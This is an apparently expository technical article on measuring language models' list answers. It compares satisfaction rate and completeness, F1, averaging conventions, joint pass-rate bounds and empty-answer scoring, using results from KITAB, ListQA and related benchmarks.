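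Adding constrained decoding, which forced every keyword into the sentence, raised both figures to 100%. But three of the four automatic scores for text quality fell, and the average time per sentence rose from under 2 seconds to about 30. A softer method, which favored the keywords without forcing them, raised the share of fully satisfied sentences to 75.5% and improved all four quality scores.

Models also leave words out when the list is long. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes IFScale, a test that requires a business report to include up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when all 500 were required, and most errors on long lists were omissions.

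A report could contain all 500 words and still leave out the company's profits, so a grader needs a second reference, such as a rubric, to check whether the report covers the business.

### Requests without a complete answer

A request to "name a few" novels from the 1970s has no complete answer, and a model that lists 8 hasn't done better than one that lists 3. It makes more sense to set a target number of novels, *N*, and measure completeness as the share of *N* that the answer reaches, capped at 100%. *N* is 3 for "name three", but for "a few" the benchmark's designers have to choose a number, and they should publish it.

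GAMUT's flexible lists work partly in this way. If a rubric lists seven suitable dishes and requires two, an answer that names any two passes the critical check. It then gets extra credit for each listed dish it names. This is reasonable for an open question about which dishes exist but would be wrong for a request to "name a few".

A valid dish that isn't on the list doesn't raise or lower the score. This partly protects a model that names dishes the rubric's author left out, but a model that names two valid dishes from outside the list still fails the critical check. A grader could avoid this by verifying unlisted dishes one at a time, which is slower but doesn't require a complete list.

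Some requests have no sensible reference. A poem about the sea doesn't have to include any particular facts, so a completeness score would measure only how closely it resembles the grader's idea of such a poem.

The reference set can also be empty, as when a request asks for an author's novels from the 1970s and the author published none in that decade. Completeness is then undefined, like the item rate of an empty list, and the right answer is to say that there are no such novels.

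## Why the two scores can move apart

For a single list, the satisfaction rate and completeness have the same numerator, which is the number of correct titles. Only the denominators differ. If the model gives *n* titles, *h* of them correct, and the reference set has *m* titles, the two scores are *h* ÷ *n* and *h* ÷ *m*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *h*, which leaves

satisfaction rate ÷ completeness = *m* ÷ *n*

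If a list contains at least one correct title, the ratio of its two scores therefore depends only on the list's length relative to the reference set. (With no correct titles, both scores are zero.) For example, if the list is half as long as the reference set, its satisfaction rate is twice its completeness. Completeness is the higher score when the list is longer than the reference set.

The three answers about the novelist with 8 novels from the 1970s fit the formula.

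| | Titles given | Correct titles | Satisfaction rate | Completeness | Reference length ÷ list length | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.667 |
| Answer B | 16 | 8 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Answer C | 10 | 6 | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 0.667 |

F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores, equals 2*h* ÷ (*n* + *m*). All three answers have the same F1, but a holiday reader and a librarian would choose differently among them, so F1 alone may not be enough.

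List length also limits how high each score can go. Only 8 novels qualify, so a list of 4 titles can't include more than half of them, and a list of 16 can't be more than half correct. Answers A and B score as high as lists of their length can. Answer C could have scored higher, since a list of 10 can reach 80% satisfaction and 100% completeness.

Suppose a model adds one more title to a list, and the title has a 70% chance of being correct. Completeness can't fall, but the satisfaction rate rises on average only if it is currently below 70%. For Answer A, the extra title would lower the expected satisfaction rate from 100% to 94% and raise the expected completeness from 50% to 59%. For Answer C, the extra title would raise both expected scores.

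Replacing a wrong title with a correct one also raises both scores. If Answer C did this once, it would have 70% satisfaction and 88% completeness. So the two scores don't have to move in opposite directions, and a model that knows more about books should do better on both.

### Short and long lists in practice

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 900 questions that require searching the web, many of them with several correct answers. Some agents stopped searching too early and missed obscure items, while others found everything and then added guesses. One of the paper's examples of the second error is a list of the eight planets plus Pluto. Its completeness is 100%, but its satisfaction rate is 8 out of 9, or 89%.

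The effect of length also appears in whole systems. *QO-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on questions about corporate events in 22,984 news articles, such as which firms announced acquisitions in both 2012 and 2022. One system searched the articles for relevant passages and had a language model answer from them. Its typical list was half as long as the reference list, and it had 45.2% precision and 25.2% recall. Another system first extracted events from all the articles into a database and then queried the database. Its typical list was 1.75 times as long as the reference list, and it had 28.4% precision and 37.9% recall.

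The database system's precision was probably higher than measured. The reference contained 614 events, while the database had more than five times as many, and some of the extra ones were real. For example, the system lost credit for naming the company Trimble in an answer about acquisitions in 2013, although Trimble did announce and complete acquisitions that year.

Gaps like this can also invalidate the formula, which holds only if the grader uses the same rule to check titles and to build the reference list. If a verifier looks up each title's date separately and accepts a novel missing from the reference list, the two scores no longer have the same numerator.

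Abdin and colleagues' one-word tolerance for title length was meant to be lenient. It makes satisfaction easier to achieve, but it makes completeness harder because they also apply it to the reference list. For the author Michael Scott, the list of books with four-word titles contains 17 books, but only about a third of those titles have exactly four words. A model that listed every title with exactly four words and no others would have a satisfaction rate of 100% and a completeness of about a third.

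### Averages over many queries

The formula doesn't hold for averages of per-query scores, which are what benchmarks report. If a model gives an answer like A to one query and like B to another, its satisfaction rate and its completeness both average 75%. The averages are equal, as they would be if both lists were the right length, even though one list was half as long as it should have been and the other twice as long.

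The formula holds again when the results of the two queries are pooled. The pooled satisfaction rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the pooled completeness is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8, which is also the 16 titles in the two reference sets divided by the 20 in the two lists. Researchers call the average of per-query scores a macro score and the score from pooled results a micro score. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) defines both for a system that looks for matching pairs of figures in company reports.

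F1 has a similar ambiguity. Answers A and B each have an F1 of 0.667, so their average F1 is 0.667, but the F1 calculated from their average scores is 0.75. *evaluation.py*, a scoring script for questions about Freebase (a large database of facts), prints both numbers. A paper that reports only "F1" should state which one it uses.

Averages also hide how the scores vary from query to query. For example, two models might answer ten queries that each have 8 correct titles. The first model gives 8 titles for every query, and 4 of them are correct. The second gives perfect lists for five queries and lists with no correct titles for the other five. Both models have an average satisfaction rate of 50% and an average completeness of 50%. The all-correct rate, the share of queries whose answer contains every wanted item and nothing else, is 0% for the first model and 50% for the second.

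Results on DeepSearchQA look more like the second model. The best system, Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 81.9%. Of its answers, 66.1% were perfect and 10.0% contained nothing correct, so the average did not come from answers that were each about 80% right. The remaining 24% or so must have had an average F1 of about 66%.

Two systems can rank differently on average F1 and on perfect answers. GPT-5 with high reasoning gave slightly more perfect answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (59.4% against 56.6%) but had a lower F1 (73.2% against 76.9%). Its F1 was lower because 19.9% of its answers were entirely wrong, compared with 12.8% of Gemini's. The difference in perfect answers is within the margin of error, but the difference in entirely wrong answers is not.

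### How often one response passes both tests

For free text, a benchmark may mark each whole response as pass or fail on each measure. A response passes on satisfaction if it meets every constraint, and on completeness if it covers the whole reference set or a minimum share that the designers choose. Let *s* be the share of responses that pass on satisfaction and *c* the share that pass on completeness. The user cares about the joint success rate, which is the share that pass on both.

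The joint rate can't exceed *s* or *c*, because every response that passes both tests passes each of them. There is also a lower limit. A share 1 − *s* of the responses fails on the constraints and a share 1 − *c* fails on completeness. Even if no response fails both tests, the share that fails at least one is only (1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*), which leaves *s* + *c* − 1 that pass both. If this number is negative, the limit is 0. So

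max(0, *s* + *c* − 1) ≤ joint success rate ≤ min(*s*, *c*)

With *s* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.6, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. For 100 responses, the possibilities look like this:

| | Pass both | Meet constraints only | Complete only | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Failures are independent | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

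All three rows have the same two headline scores, but the top row has twice as many fully successful responses as the bottom row.

The gap between the limits widens with more tests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the limits for any number of tests and shows that both are attainable, so nobody can narrow them without more information. If a system passes each of four tests 75% of the time, the rate at which it passes all four can be anywhere from 0% to 75%. The paper calls the lower limit "right and useless" in such cases. Multiplying the rates gives 32%, but this assumes that the tests are independent, which may be false.

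Failures on different constraints tend to overlap. Xu and colleagues found that models met two constraints at once 3 percentage points more often than they would if failures were independent, and three constraints 6 points more often, because some tasks were hard whatever the constraint. Failures of satisfaction and completeness could overlap in the same way if a difficult topic causes both. But some constraints make completeness harder, as in the tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. Every response that obeys that rule probably leaves something out, which would put the joint rate close to its lower limit.

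*ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents (language models that edit software) complete a task and whether they follow a checklist of instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an agent program called Cline, completed 43.6% of tasks and passed the whole checklist on 19.0%. It therefore did both on at most 19.0% of tasks, and completed at least 24.6% while breaking some instruction. The share where it did both could be as low as 0, because the two rates add up to less than 100%.

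Across the 18 setups in one comparison, agents that completed more tasks also had higher compliance scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But within a setup, completed tasks passed the whole checklist only 1.7 points more often on average than failed tasks did, so completing a particular task is only weak evidence that the agent followed the instructions. Some failed tasks also pass the checklist too easily, because an agent that changes nothing breaks no prohibitions.

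The best solution is to measure the joint rate directly. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, does this by scoring each task 1 if the agent reached the goal without breaking any constraint, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the joint rate. Multiplying the share of tasks where the agent reached the goal by the share where it broke no constraint would give the same result only if the two kinds of failure were independent.

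A joint rate doesn't replace the separate scores. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports how many runs an agent finished and how many it finished without a violation. The difference is the share of runs in which the agent finished but broke a rule. That share leaves out violations in unfinished runs, so it can't give the overall rate of compliance. A reader needs *s*, *c* and the joint rate to work out the shares of all four possible outcomes in the table above.

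### Empty answers and empty reference sets

An empty list has no defined satisfaction rate, and a query with no correct items has no defined completeness. Neither case is rare. Abdin and colleagues added queries that no book matches, such as those asking for a starting letter that none of the author's titles has. These make up 7.99% of their queries with one constraint on the books. Average completeness can change by up to 8 points depending on how a grader scores these queries.

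In a small example, two models, a guesser and an abstainer, answer ten queries that ask for novels. Eight of the queries have 8 correct titles each, and the other two have none. On the four easiest queries, both models give the same 5 titles per query, 4 of them correct (80% satisfaction and 50% completeness). On the four harder queries, the guesser gives 10 titles per query, 2 of them correct (20% satisfaction and 25% completeness), and the abstainer gives none. On the two queries with no correct titles, the guesser gives made-up titles and the abstainer again gives none.

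| Satisfaction score for an empty answer | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 32% |
| Left out of the average | 40% | 80% |
| 100% | 40% | 92% |
| 100% if the reference set is also empty, otherwise 0% | 40% | 52% |

| Completeness score for an empty reference set | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Left out of the average | 37.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% |
| 100% if the answer is also empty, otherwise 0% | 30% | 40% |

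The abstainer's satisfaction rate ranges from 32% to 92% for the same ten answers, and each table contains a convention that reverses the ranking.

Scoring empty answers as 0% discourages abstaining, because a guess can't score lower. If they score 100%, a model could get a perfect satisfaction rate by never answering. Leaving them out is only slightly safer, since a model could answer one easy query, skip the rest, and still score perfectly. Pooling has the same effect as leaving them out, because an empty list adds nothing to the numerator or denominator.

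All of these conventions are in use. In the programming library scikit-learn, *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 with a warning by default, but the programmer can choose 1 or exclusion instead. The Freebase script gives an empty answer a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, and stops with an error if the reference list is empty. *TyDi QA* (2020), a test of question answering in many languages, counts a question towards precision only if the model gave an answer, and towards recall only if an answer exists.

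Papers can define the same metric differently. *MARS* (2026) describes "Macro F1 QALD" as a score computed only on questions the system answered. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering via SPARQL Silhouette Generation* (2021) uses the same name for a score that includes unanswered questions and gives them a precision of 1. Two papers could therefore report different values of this metric for identical answers.

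How empty answers are counted matters a great deal for systems that often return nothing. Zhang and colleagues left empty answers out of their precision figures but published how common those answers were, so readers can calculate precision under other conventions.

| System | Empty answers | Precision, empty = 0% | Precision, empty left out | Precision, empty = 100% | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
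| Model given the relevant articles | 17.1% | 64.9% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 52.2% |
| Passage search | 32.7% | 30.4% | 45.2% | 63.1% | 25.2% |
| Database | 11.8% | 25.0% | 28.4% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
| Graph of companies and events, local search | 90.2% | 2.6% | 26.4% | 92.8% | 0.9% |

The graph system found almost nothing, but it would have the highest precision of the four if empty answers counted as fully correct.

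The most sensible convention is probably to give full marks when the answer and the reference set are both empty, as in the last row of the two small tables and in *SPARQL Silhouette Generation*. A model that never answers then gets credit only for queries with no correct items, which would be about 8% of the one-constraint queries of Abdin and colleagues. When correct titles exist, a blank answer still gets the same zero as ten invented titles, although most users would prefer the blank. Publishing the share of empty answers next to the two scores helps readers distinguish blank answers from invented ones.

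An empty list can mean either that no such items exist or that the model doesn't know. When Zhang and colleagues asked which firms met two conditions at once, the model that had all the relevant articles returned an empty list for 83 of 91 questions. A user would reasonably conclude that no firm qualified.

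## Book lists: the same model scored both ways

On *KITAB*, the book dataset by Abdin and colleagues, a model's satisfaction rate and completeness often differ widely. Some of these gaps reflect the models' abilities, and others come from the rules of the test.

### What the dataset contains

Abdin and colleagues drew 20,000 writers at random from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They removed anyone born before 1850 and anyone with fewer than 10 or more than 300 works on record. Of the rest, 599 had at least five books in Open Library, a public catalogue. They added 12 well-known authors by hand, for a total of 611. Of the 12,989 queries about these authors, 8,239 place one constraint on the books and 4,750 place two, such as a first letter and a range of years.

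Constrainedness is the share of an author's books that a constraint rules out. If the author has *N* books and *S* of them qualify, it is 1 − *S* ÷ *N*. For example, the dataset lists 31 books for Gabriel García Márquez, and only two of the titles end in "a" (*Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*). The constrainedness of that query is 1 − 2 ÷ 31, or 94%.

| Constraint (one per query) | Queries | Average constrainedness |
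|---|---|---|
| Title starts with a given letter | 598 | 90% |
| Title ends with a given letter | 482 | 89% |
| Title has a given number of words | 1,672 | 53% |
| Title contains a person's name | 611 | 77% |
| Title contains no person's name | 611 | 23% |
| Title contains a city's name | 611 | 92% |
| Title contains no city's name | 611 | 8% |
| Published in a given range of years | 3,043 | 80% |
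| All | 8,239 | 67% |

Abdin and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 under three main conditions. The model answered from memory, chose from a supplied list of all the author's books with their dates, or wrote such a list itself and then chose from it. The supplied list imitates a perfect search engine, so mistakes made with it can't come from a lack of knowledge about the author. In a separate test, the models judged one title at a time.

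### Matching titles to books

A program decides which book, if any, each title in an answer refers to. It accepts a match if one title contains the other or if the two are at least 80% similar in spelling, so *Gödel, Escher, Bach* matches the version with the subtitle. When several titles match the same book, the group satisfies the constraint if any of them does. To measure completeness, the program checks whether each book on the reference list has a match in the answer.

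These rules are deliberately lenient, and sometimes too lenient. For example, one of the books listed for Johnston McCulley is called *Demon*, so any invented title containing the word "demon" would match it.

To see how many books were missing from the reference lists, Abdin and colleagues took 200 queries for each model and searched the web for the titles that the program had marked as irrelevant. In 5% of the GPT-4 queries and 6% of the GPT-3.5 queries, at least one of those titles was by the author. The share of titles wrongly marked is lower, since most answers contain several titles.

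This check finds only missing books that a model happened to name. The lists also contain wrong entries, which it doesn't find. The García Márquez list counts *100 Years of Solitude* and *One Hundred Years of Solitude* as two separate books, and it dates *The Autumn of the Patriarch* to 2008, though the book came out in 1975. McCulley's *Captain Fly-by-Night* is dated 2012, although he died in 1958. A model that gives the true dates from memory loses points for them. This doesn't happen when the prompt supplies the dataset's own dates.

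Abdin and colleagues don't say how they score an empty answer. Their average satisfying, unsatisfying and irrelevant shares add up to 100% for every type of constraint, apart from rounding. The sums would be lower if empty answers scored zero on all three, so the program probably either leaves them out or counts each one entirely in one group. The second possibility would help to explain why GPT-4 did unusually well on city names. From memory, it got 31% of those queries entirely right, compared with at most 11% for any other constraint. Many authors probably have no title with a city in it, and an empty answer may have counted as fully correct for them.

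### GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but its results on *KITAB* are the most detailed. These are its scores on queries with one constraint.

| Constraint | Satisfaction, from memory | Completeness, from memory | Satisfaction, list supplied | Completeness, list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a letter | 50% | 29% | 79% | 83% |
| Ends with a letter | 23% | 15% | 31% | 46% |
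| Number of words | 61% | 7% | 63% | 39% |
| Person's name | 41% | 16% | 84% | 61% |
| No person's name | 57% | 25% | 90% | 83% |
| City's name | 77% | 33% | 66% | 38% |
| No city's name | 59% | 31% | 93% | 91% |
| Range of years | 46% | 31% | 90% | 88% |
| All | 51% | 24% | 78% | 70% |

When GPT-4 answered from memory, satisfaction was higher than completeness for every constraint. One reason may be that each answer was limited to 400 tokens. GPT-4 had to justify each title in one or two sentences, so it probably had room for only about ten. However, when it wrote its own list of the author's books first, the limit was 3,000 tokens and completeness was still only 26%. The 400-token limit therefore does not explain most of the low completeness from memory.

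The widest gap is for the number of words, with 61% satisfaction and 7% completeness. Much of this gap probably comes from the one-word tolerance, which lengthens the reference lists, as it did for Michael Scott's books. This seems to happen throughout the dataset, because the average constrainedness of these queries is 53%, and almost half of a typical author's titles are unlikely to have exactly the requested length.

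GPT-4's 39% with the list supplied looks less like a failure to find the books if a perfect answer can score only about a third, as it would for Scott. GPT-4 still wasn't good at counting words, since 37% of the titles it gave missed the target by more than one word.

For last letters, the order of the scores reverses when the list is in the prompt, and completeness (46%) is higher than satisfaction (31%). In the García Márquez example, the prompt listed all 31 titles, but GPT-4 answered *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*, neither of which ends in "a". Abdin and colleagues suggest that last letters are hard because a model has to plan a title several tokens ahead. That makes sense when the model produces titles from memory, but it can't be the whole explanation when the titles are already in the prompt.

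The small number of qualifying titles accounts for much of the low satisfaction rate, because even a modest error rate then lets in more wrong titles than right ones. In the test on single titles, half of which met the constraint, GPT-4 judged the last letter correctly 80% of the time. If it made errors at the same rate on a list of 100 titles, 11 of which end in the right letter, it would accept about 9 of those 11 and about 18 of the other 89. Only a third of its answer would then be correct, close to the actual 31%.

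The same calculation predicts a completeness of 80%, far above the actual 46%, so GPT-4 seems to have left out titles that it could have recognized one at a time. (The calculation doesn't work for every constraint. For titles with a person's name, it predicts 41% satisfaction, and GPT-4 reached 84%.)

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a cleaner way to separate recognizing items from listing them. A model receives a list of words and a rule that requires no outside knowledge. In one task it has to list every word that fits the rule, and in the other it answers yes or no for each word. Both tasks use the same words, so a lower score on the listing task must come from trouble compiling the list or from stopping too soon.

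The supplied list helped most with dates, where satisfaction rose from 46% to 90% and completeness from 31% to 88%. Some of this increase may be spurious, because the prompt also gave GPT-4 the dataset's mistaken dates. The size of any spurious increase is unknown, since the manual check didn't cover dates.

Abdin and colleagues measured an author's popularity by the number of website links on the author's Wikidata page. GPT-4 gave many irrelevant titles for authors with fewer than 10 links. It gave fewer for more popular authors, but the improvement soon leveled off. Satisfaction and completeness did not clearly rise with popularity.

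### Copying the whole list

When the prompt contains all the author's books, a program could repeat the entire list without using the constraint. Its completeness would be 100% on every query that has a correct answer, and its satisfaction rate would be the share of the books that qualify, which is 1 minus constrainedness. Abdin and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it follows from their figures.

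The table below compares copying with GPT-4 on F1, which here combines the average satisfaction rate with the average completeness.

| Constraint | Satisfaction from copying | F1 from copying | F1 of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city's name | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| No person's name | 77% | 87% | 86% |
| Number of words | 47% | 64% | 48% |
| Person's name | 23% | 37% | 71% |
| Range of years | 20% | 33% | 89% |
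| Ends with a letter | 11% | 20% | 37% |
| Starts with a letter | 10% | 18% | 81% |
| City's name | 8% | 15% | 48% |

GPT-4's best-looking result, 93% satisfaction and 91% completeness for titles without a city, is therefore worse than it seems, because copying every title would give 92% and 100%. If these averages applied to an author with 100 books, 8 of them with a city in the title, GPT-4's answer would contain about 90 titles. Of the 10 it removed, only 2 would have a city in the title, and it should have kept the other 8.

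The same calculation shows that GPT-4 does filter well by publication year. Of 100 books, 20 fall in the right range, and GPT-4 would keep about 18 of them and only 2 of the other 80. This filtering is much better than for titles without a city, even though the scores of 90% and 88% are slightly lower.

Abdin and colleagues note that constraints like "no city" are easier to satisfy. The baseline measures how much easier, and it is simple to compute when the reference data are available. The average constrainedness belongs next to the scores because a satisfaction rate of 90% is impressive if 20% of the candidates qualify, but worse than choosing at random if 92% do.

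### When the model writes the list first

Having GPT-4 list all the books it could recall by an author before choosing from them raised completeness slightly, from 24% to 26%. But satisfaction fell from 51% to 49%, because the share of irrelevant titles rose from 26% to 33%. In the initial lists, 42% of the titles were irrelevant, and filtering by the constraint removed some but not most of these errors.

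Sometimes the constraint influenced the list that the model was supposed to write before applying it. One query asked for titles starting with "v" by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote about Latin American politics. GPT-4 listed *Vatican and the Kremlin* and *Vatican in World Politics*, then four books about the Catholic Church and European regimes. None of the six is by Fitzgibbon. The book it should have found was *Visual Outline of Latin American History*.

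In 2024, Balachandran and colleagues repeated this test with nine models. Writing the list first raised the completeness of every model, most of all for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 9.8% to 17.6%), but it lowered the satisfaction rate of six. GPT-4o's completeness, for example, rose from 20.3% to 24.6%, while its satisfaction rate fell from 53.7% to 49.3%. A developer who looked at only one score could conclude that the extra step helps or hurts, depending on which score it was.

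### Nine models in 2024

The same tests show how much the choice of measure affects a ranking. These are the results for queries with two constraints and the list supplied.

| Model | Satisfaction rate | Completeness | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 53.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.1% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.6% | 48.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.7% | 58.8% | 29.9% |
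| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9% | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2% | 49.0% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 52.8% | 50.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4 1106 Preview | 51.6% | 54.1% | 18.3% |

GPT-4 1106 Preview, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, ranks last on satisfaction and second on completeness. Llama 3.1 70B ranks third on satisfaction and last on completeness. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.12, so a model's rank on one measure barely predicts its rank on the other.

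About 27% of the titles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were wrong, compared with 35% from Claude 3 Opus. But Opus found 59% of the books the user wanted, while Sonnet found 53%, so Opus is the better choice if someone is going to check every title anyway.

The all-correct rate, in contrast, ranks the models almost exactly as satisfaction does (a correlation of 0.98). This may be because the models' scores span 21.5 points on satisfaction and only 10.3 on completeness. Although the all-correct rate is the strictest measure, it doesn't replace the completeness score in this test, because it would put GPT-4 1106 Preview at the bottom and hide the fact that only one model found more of the books.

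Similar reversals occur when models answer from memory. With one constraint, GPT-4 1106 Preview had the highest completeness (23.3%) but only the fifth-highest satisfaction rate (47.0%). In Balachandran and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the best satisfaction rates, but Llama 3.1 405B ranks sixth on completeness, with 16.8%. The figures therefore don't support their statement that these three models also have the highest completeness.

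These differences are probably not just random variation between runs. Balachandran and colleagues ran the larger tests twice, and the overall scores changed by less than half a point. Gaps of a point or two between models are still too small to matter much, because the reference lists contain errors.

Differences in list length are the most likely cause of the reversals, since a longer list can only help completeness but tends to contain more errors. The published tables don't give lengths, but the ratio of the two scores is a rough guide to them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, satisfaction is well above completeness, which suggests its lists were too short. For GPT-4 1106 Preview, the scores are close, which suggests longer lists with more wrong titles.

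Balachandran and colleagues also found that queries about word count had some of the highest satisfaction rates and some of the lowest completeness scores. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023, and the cause may be the same if the scoring still used the one-word tolerance.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (April 2025), Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether training a model to do this affects its book lists. Marah Abdin is the first author of both this report and *KITAB*. The team created Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, on more than 1.4 million prompts with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was trained further on about 6,000 math problems.

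They report precision and recall, which correspond to satisfaction rate and completeness, for queries with one constraint.

| Model | Satisfaction, from memory | Completeness, from memory | Satisfaction, list supplied | Completeness, list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 19.3% | 8.2% | 88.5% | 68.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 23.2% | 4.9% | 93.8% | 74.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 27.6% | 6.3% | 93.6% | 75.4% |
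| o3-mini | 37.9% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 20.3% | 84.7% | 69.2% |

When Phi-4 was given the list, the training improved both of its scores and brought it close to o3-mini. When Phi-4 worked from memory, the training raised satisfaction by 4 points but cut completeness from 8.2% to 4.9%. The gap between the two scores is even wider for o3-mini, which has the second-highest satisfaction rate from memory and the lowest completeness.

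Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the scores from memory are low because the models are small. This plausibly explains why GPT-4o does so much better. It doesn't explain the drop in completeness, because Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning are the same size.

A better explanation is that the trained model gives shorter lists. If the two scores came from one pooled set of answers, Phi-4 would name about 42 titles for every 100 on the reference lists, 8 of them correct. Phi-4-reasoning would name about 21, 5 of them correct. About 3 of the 21 titles it dropped (15%) would be correct, compared with 19% of Phi-4's titles, so the result would be only slightly better than dropping titles at random. These numbers are rough because averages over queries can differ from pooled scores.

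Another possibility is that Phi-4-reasoning gave more empty answers. If the scoring leaves those out of the satisfaction average or counts them as fully satisfying, answering fewer queries could raise satisfaction and lower completeness even if the model was no better at choosing titles. The report doesn't include the share of empty answers, which would settle this.

The training material may also have weakened the model's knowledge of books. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues favored prompts that require several steps of reasoning over prompts that mainly test factual recall, and most of the material concerned science, math and code. But knowledge loss alone would probably lower both scores, so it could explain the results only if the lists also became shorter.

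The test settings also differed. Phi-4 ran once at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely token, while the two reasoning versions' scores are averages over five runs at temperature 0.8, which adds randomness. This could explain part of the difference between Phi-4 and the reasoning versions, but probably not a 40% drop in completeness.

Phi-4-reasoning found more of the correct books than Phi-4 when the list of titles was supplied, so reasoning training doesn't make a model give short lists in every situation. Phi-4-reasoning seems to have given shorter lists only when it had to rely on memory, which is reasonable if most of the titles it recalls are wrong.

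### Newer closed-list tests

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables, such as which college teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Some questions require only a list, and others also require details about each item, such as the team's record and result. The benchmark measures recall by searching the whole response for each item on the reference list, and precision by checking each listed item against the reference. These are some of the scores from memory.

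| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 63.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking | 52.1% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 50.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, thinking | 38.1% | 44.8% |

The two measures still rank some models differently. Of the two small models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has the higher recall, but GPT-5.4 mini leads by 14 points on precision. Formatting explains part of that gap. On questions that called for a plain list, Flash Lite almost always added details, and its precision was only 28.5%. On questions that called for details, its precision was 52.1%. GPT-5.4 mini had higher precision on those questions (60.7%) and lower recall (39.6% against 45.7%),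 so the ranking still reverses, but the precision gap is smaller.

Thinking raised both scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that reasoning before an answer doesn't have to reduce completeness, even when a model works from memory. The comparison is also cleaner than the one with Phi-4 because it tests the same model with thinking on and off, rather than a model before and after further training.

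*ListQA* restricts list length more than *KITAB* does. Every reference list has 3 to 10 items, averaging 4.67, and the prompt includes an instruction to stay within that range, so a model can't raise its recall by listing 50 candidates. The limits make scores easier to compare, but they remove part of the task, since a user who asks for all the books by an author usually doesn't know how many there are.

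Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then gave some of the models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. They report a single F1 score, using a judge model to check whether each matched item was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, from 16.0% to 80.5%. As in *KITAB*, access to the information greatly improved the lists but didn't make them perfect. Without separate precision and recall, it isn't clear whether the remaining errors were wrong items or missing ones.

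When Zhang and colleagues tested a model on questions about corporate events, omissions were the larger problem. Even when the model had all the relevant articles, its typical list was only two thirds as long as the reference list, and 1.2% of its lists were more than twice as long as the reference.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) treats wrong items more strictly. It asks models about little-known facts with several verified accounts, and a judge model labels each response complete, partial, or failed. A response is complete if it gives all the accounts and no errors, partial if it gives only some of them and no errors, and failed if it gives none or contains any error. Conditional completeness is the number of complete responses divided by the number that are complete or partial.

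Under this rule, the list with 4 of the 8 correct novels is partial, and the list with all 8 plus 8 wrong ones fails. The measure is useful for checking whether error-free responses are also complete. But it ignores failed responses, so a model that is complete on 5 questions and fails on 95 has a conditional completeness of 100%. It should therefore be reported with the failure rate.

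## Free text: constraints met, content lost

In free text, a model can meet a constraint but give an answer with much less content than it would without the constraint. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from seven instruction-tuned models (models given further training in answering requests).

They wrote 40 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to prepare for a technical job interview, and tried each with eight bans on wording or punctuation. A judge model was then given the constrained answer and the unconstrained baseline, in random order, and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, or how thoroughly an answer covers the topic, with details and examples. The judge had no list of facts to check against, so this rating is not a completeness score.

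These are the results for two of the models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B, satisfaction | Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | Qwen 2.5 7B, satisfaction | Qwen 2.5 7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 99.2% | −31% | 97.5% | −71% |
| Colons | 65.8% | −28% | 96.7% | −44% |
| Semicolons | 100% | −26% | 83.3% | −42% |
| Bullet points and lists | 100% | −17% | 100% | −18% |
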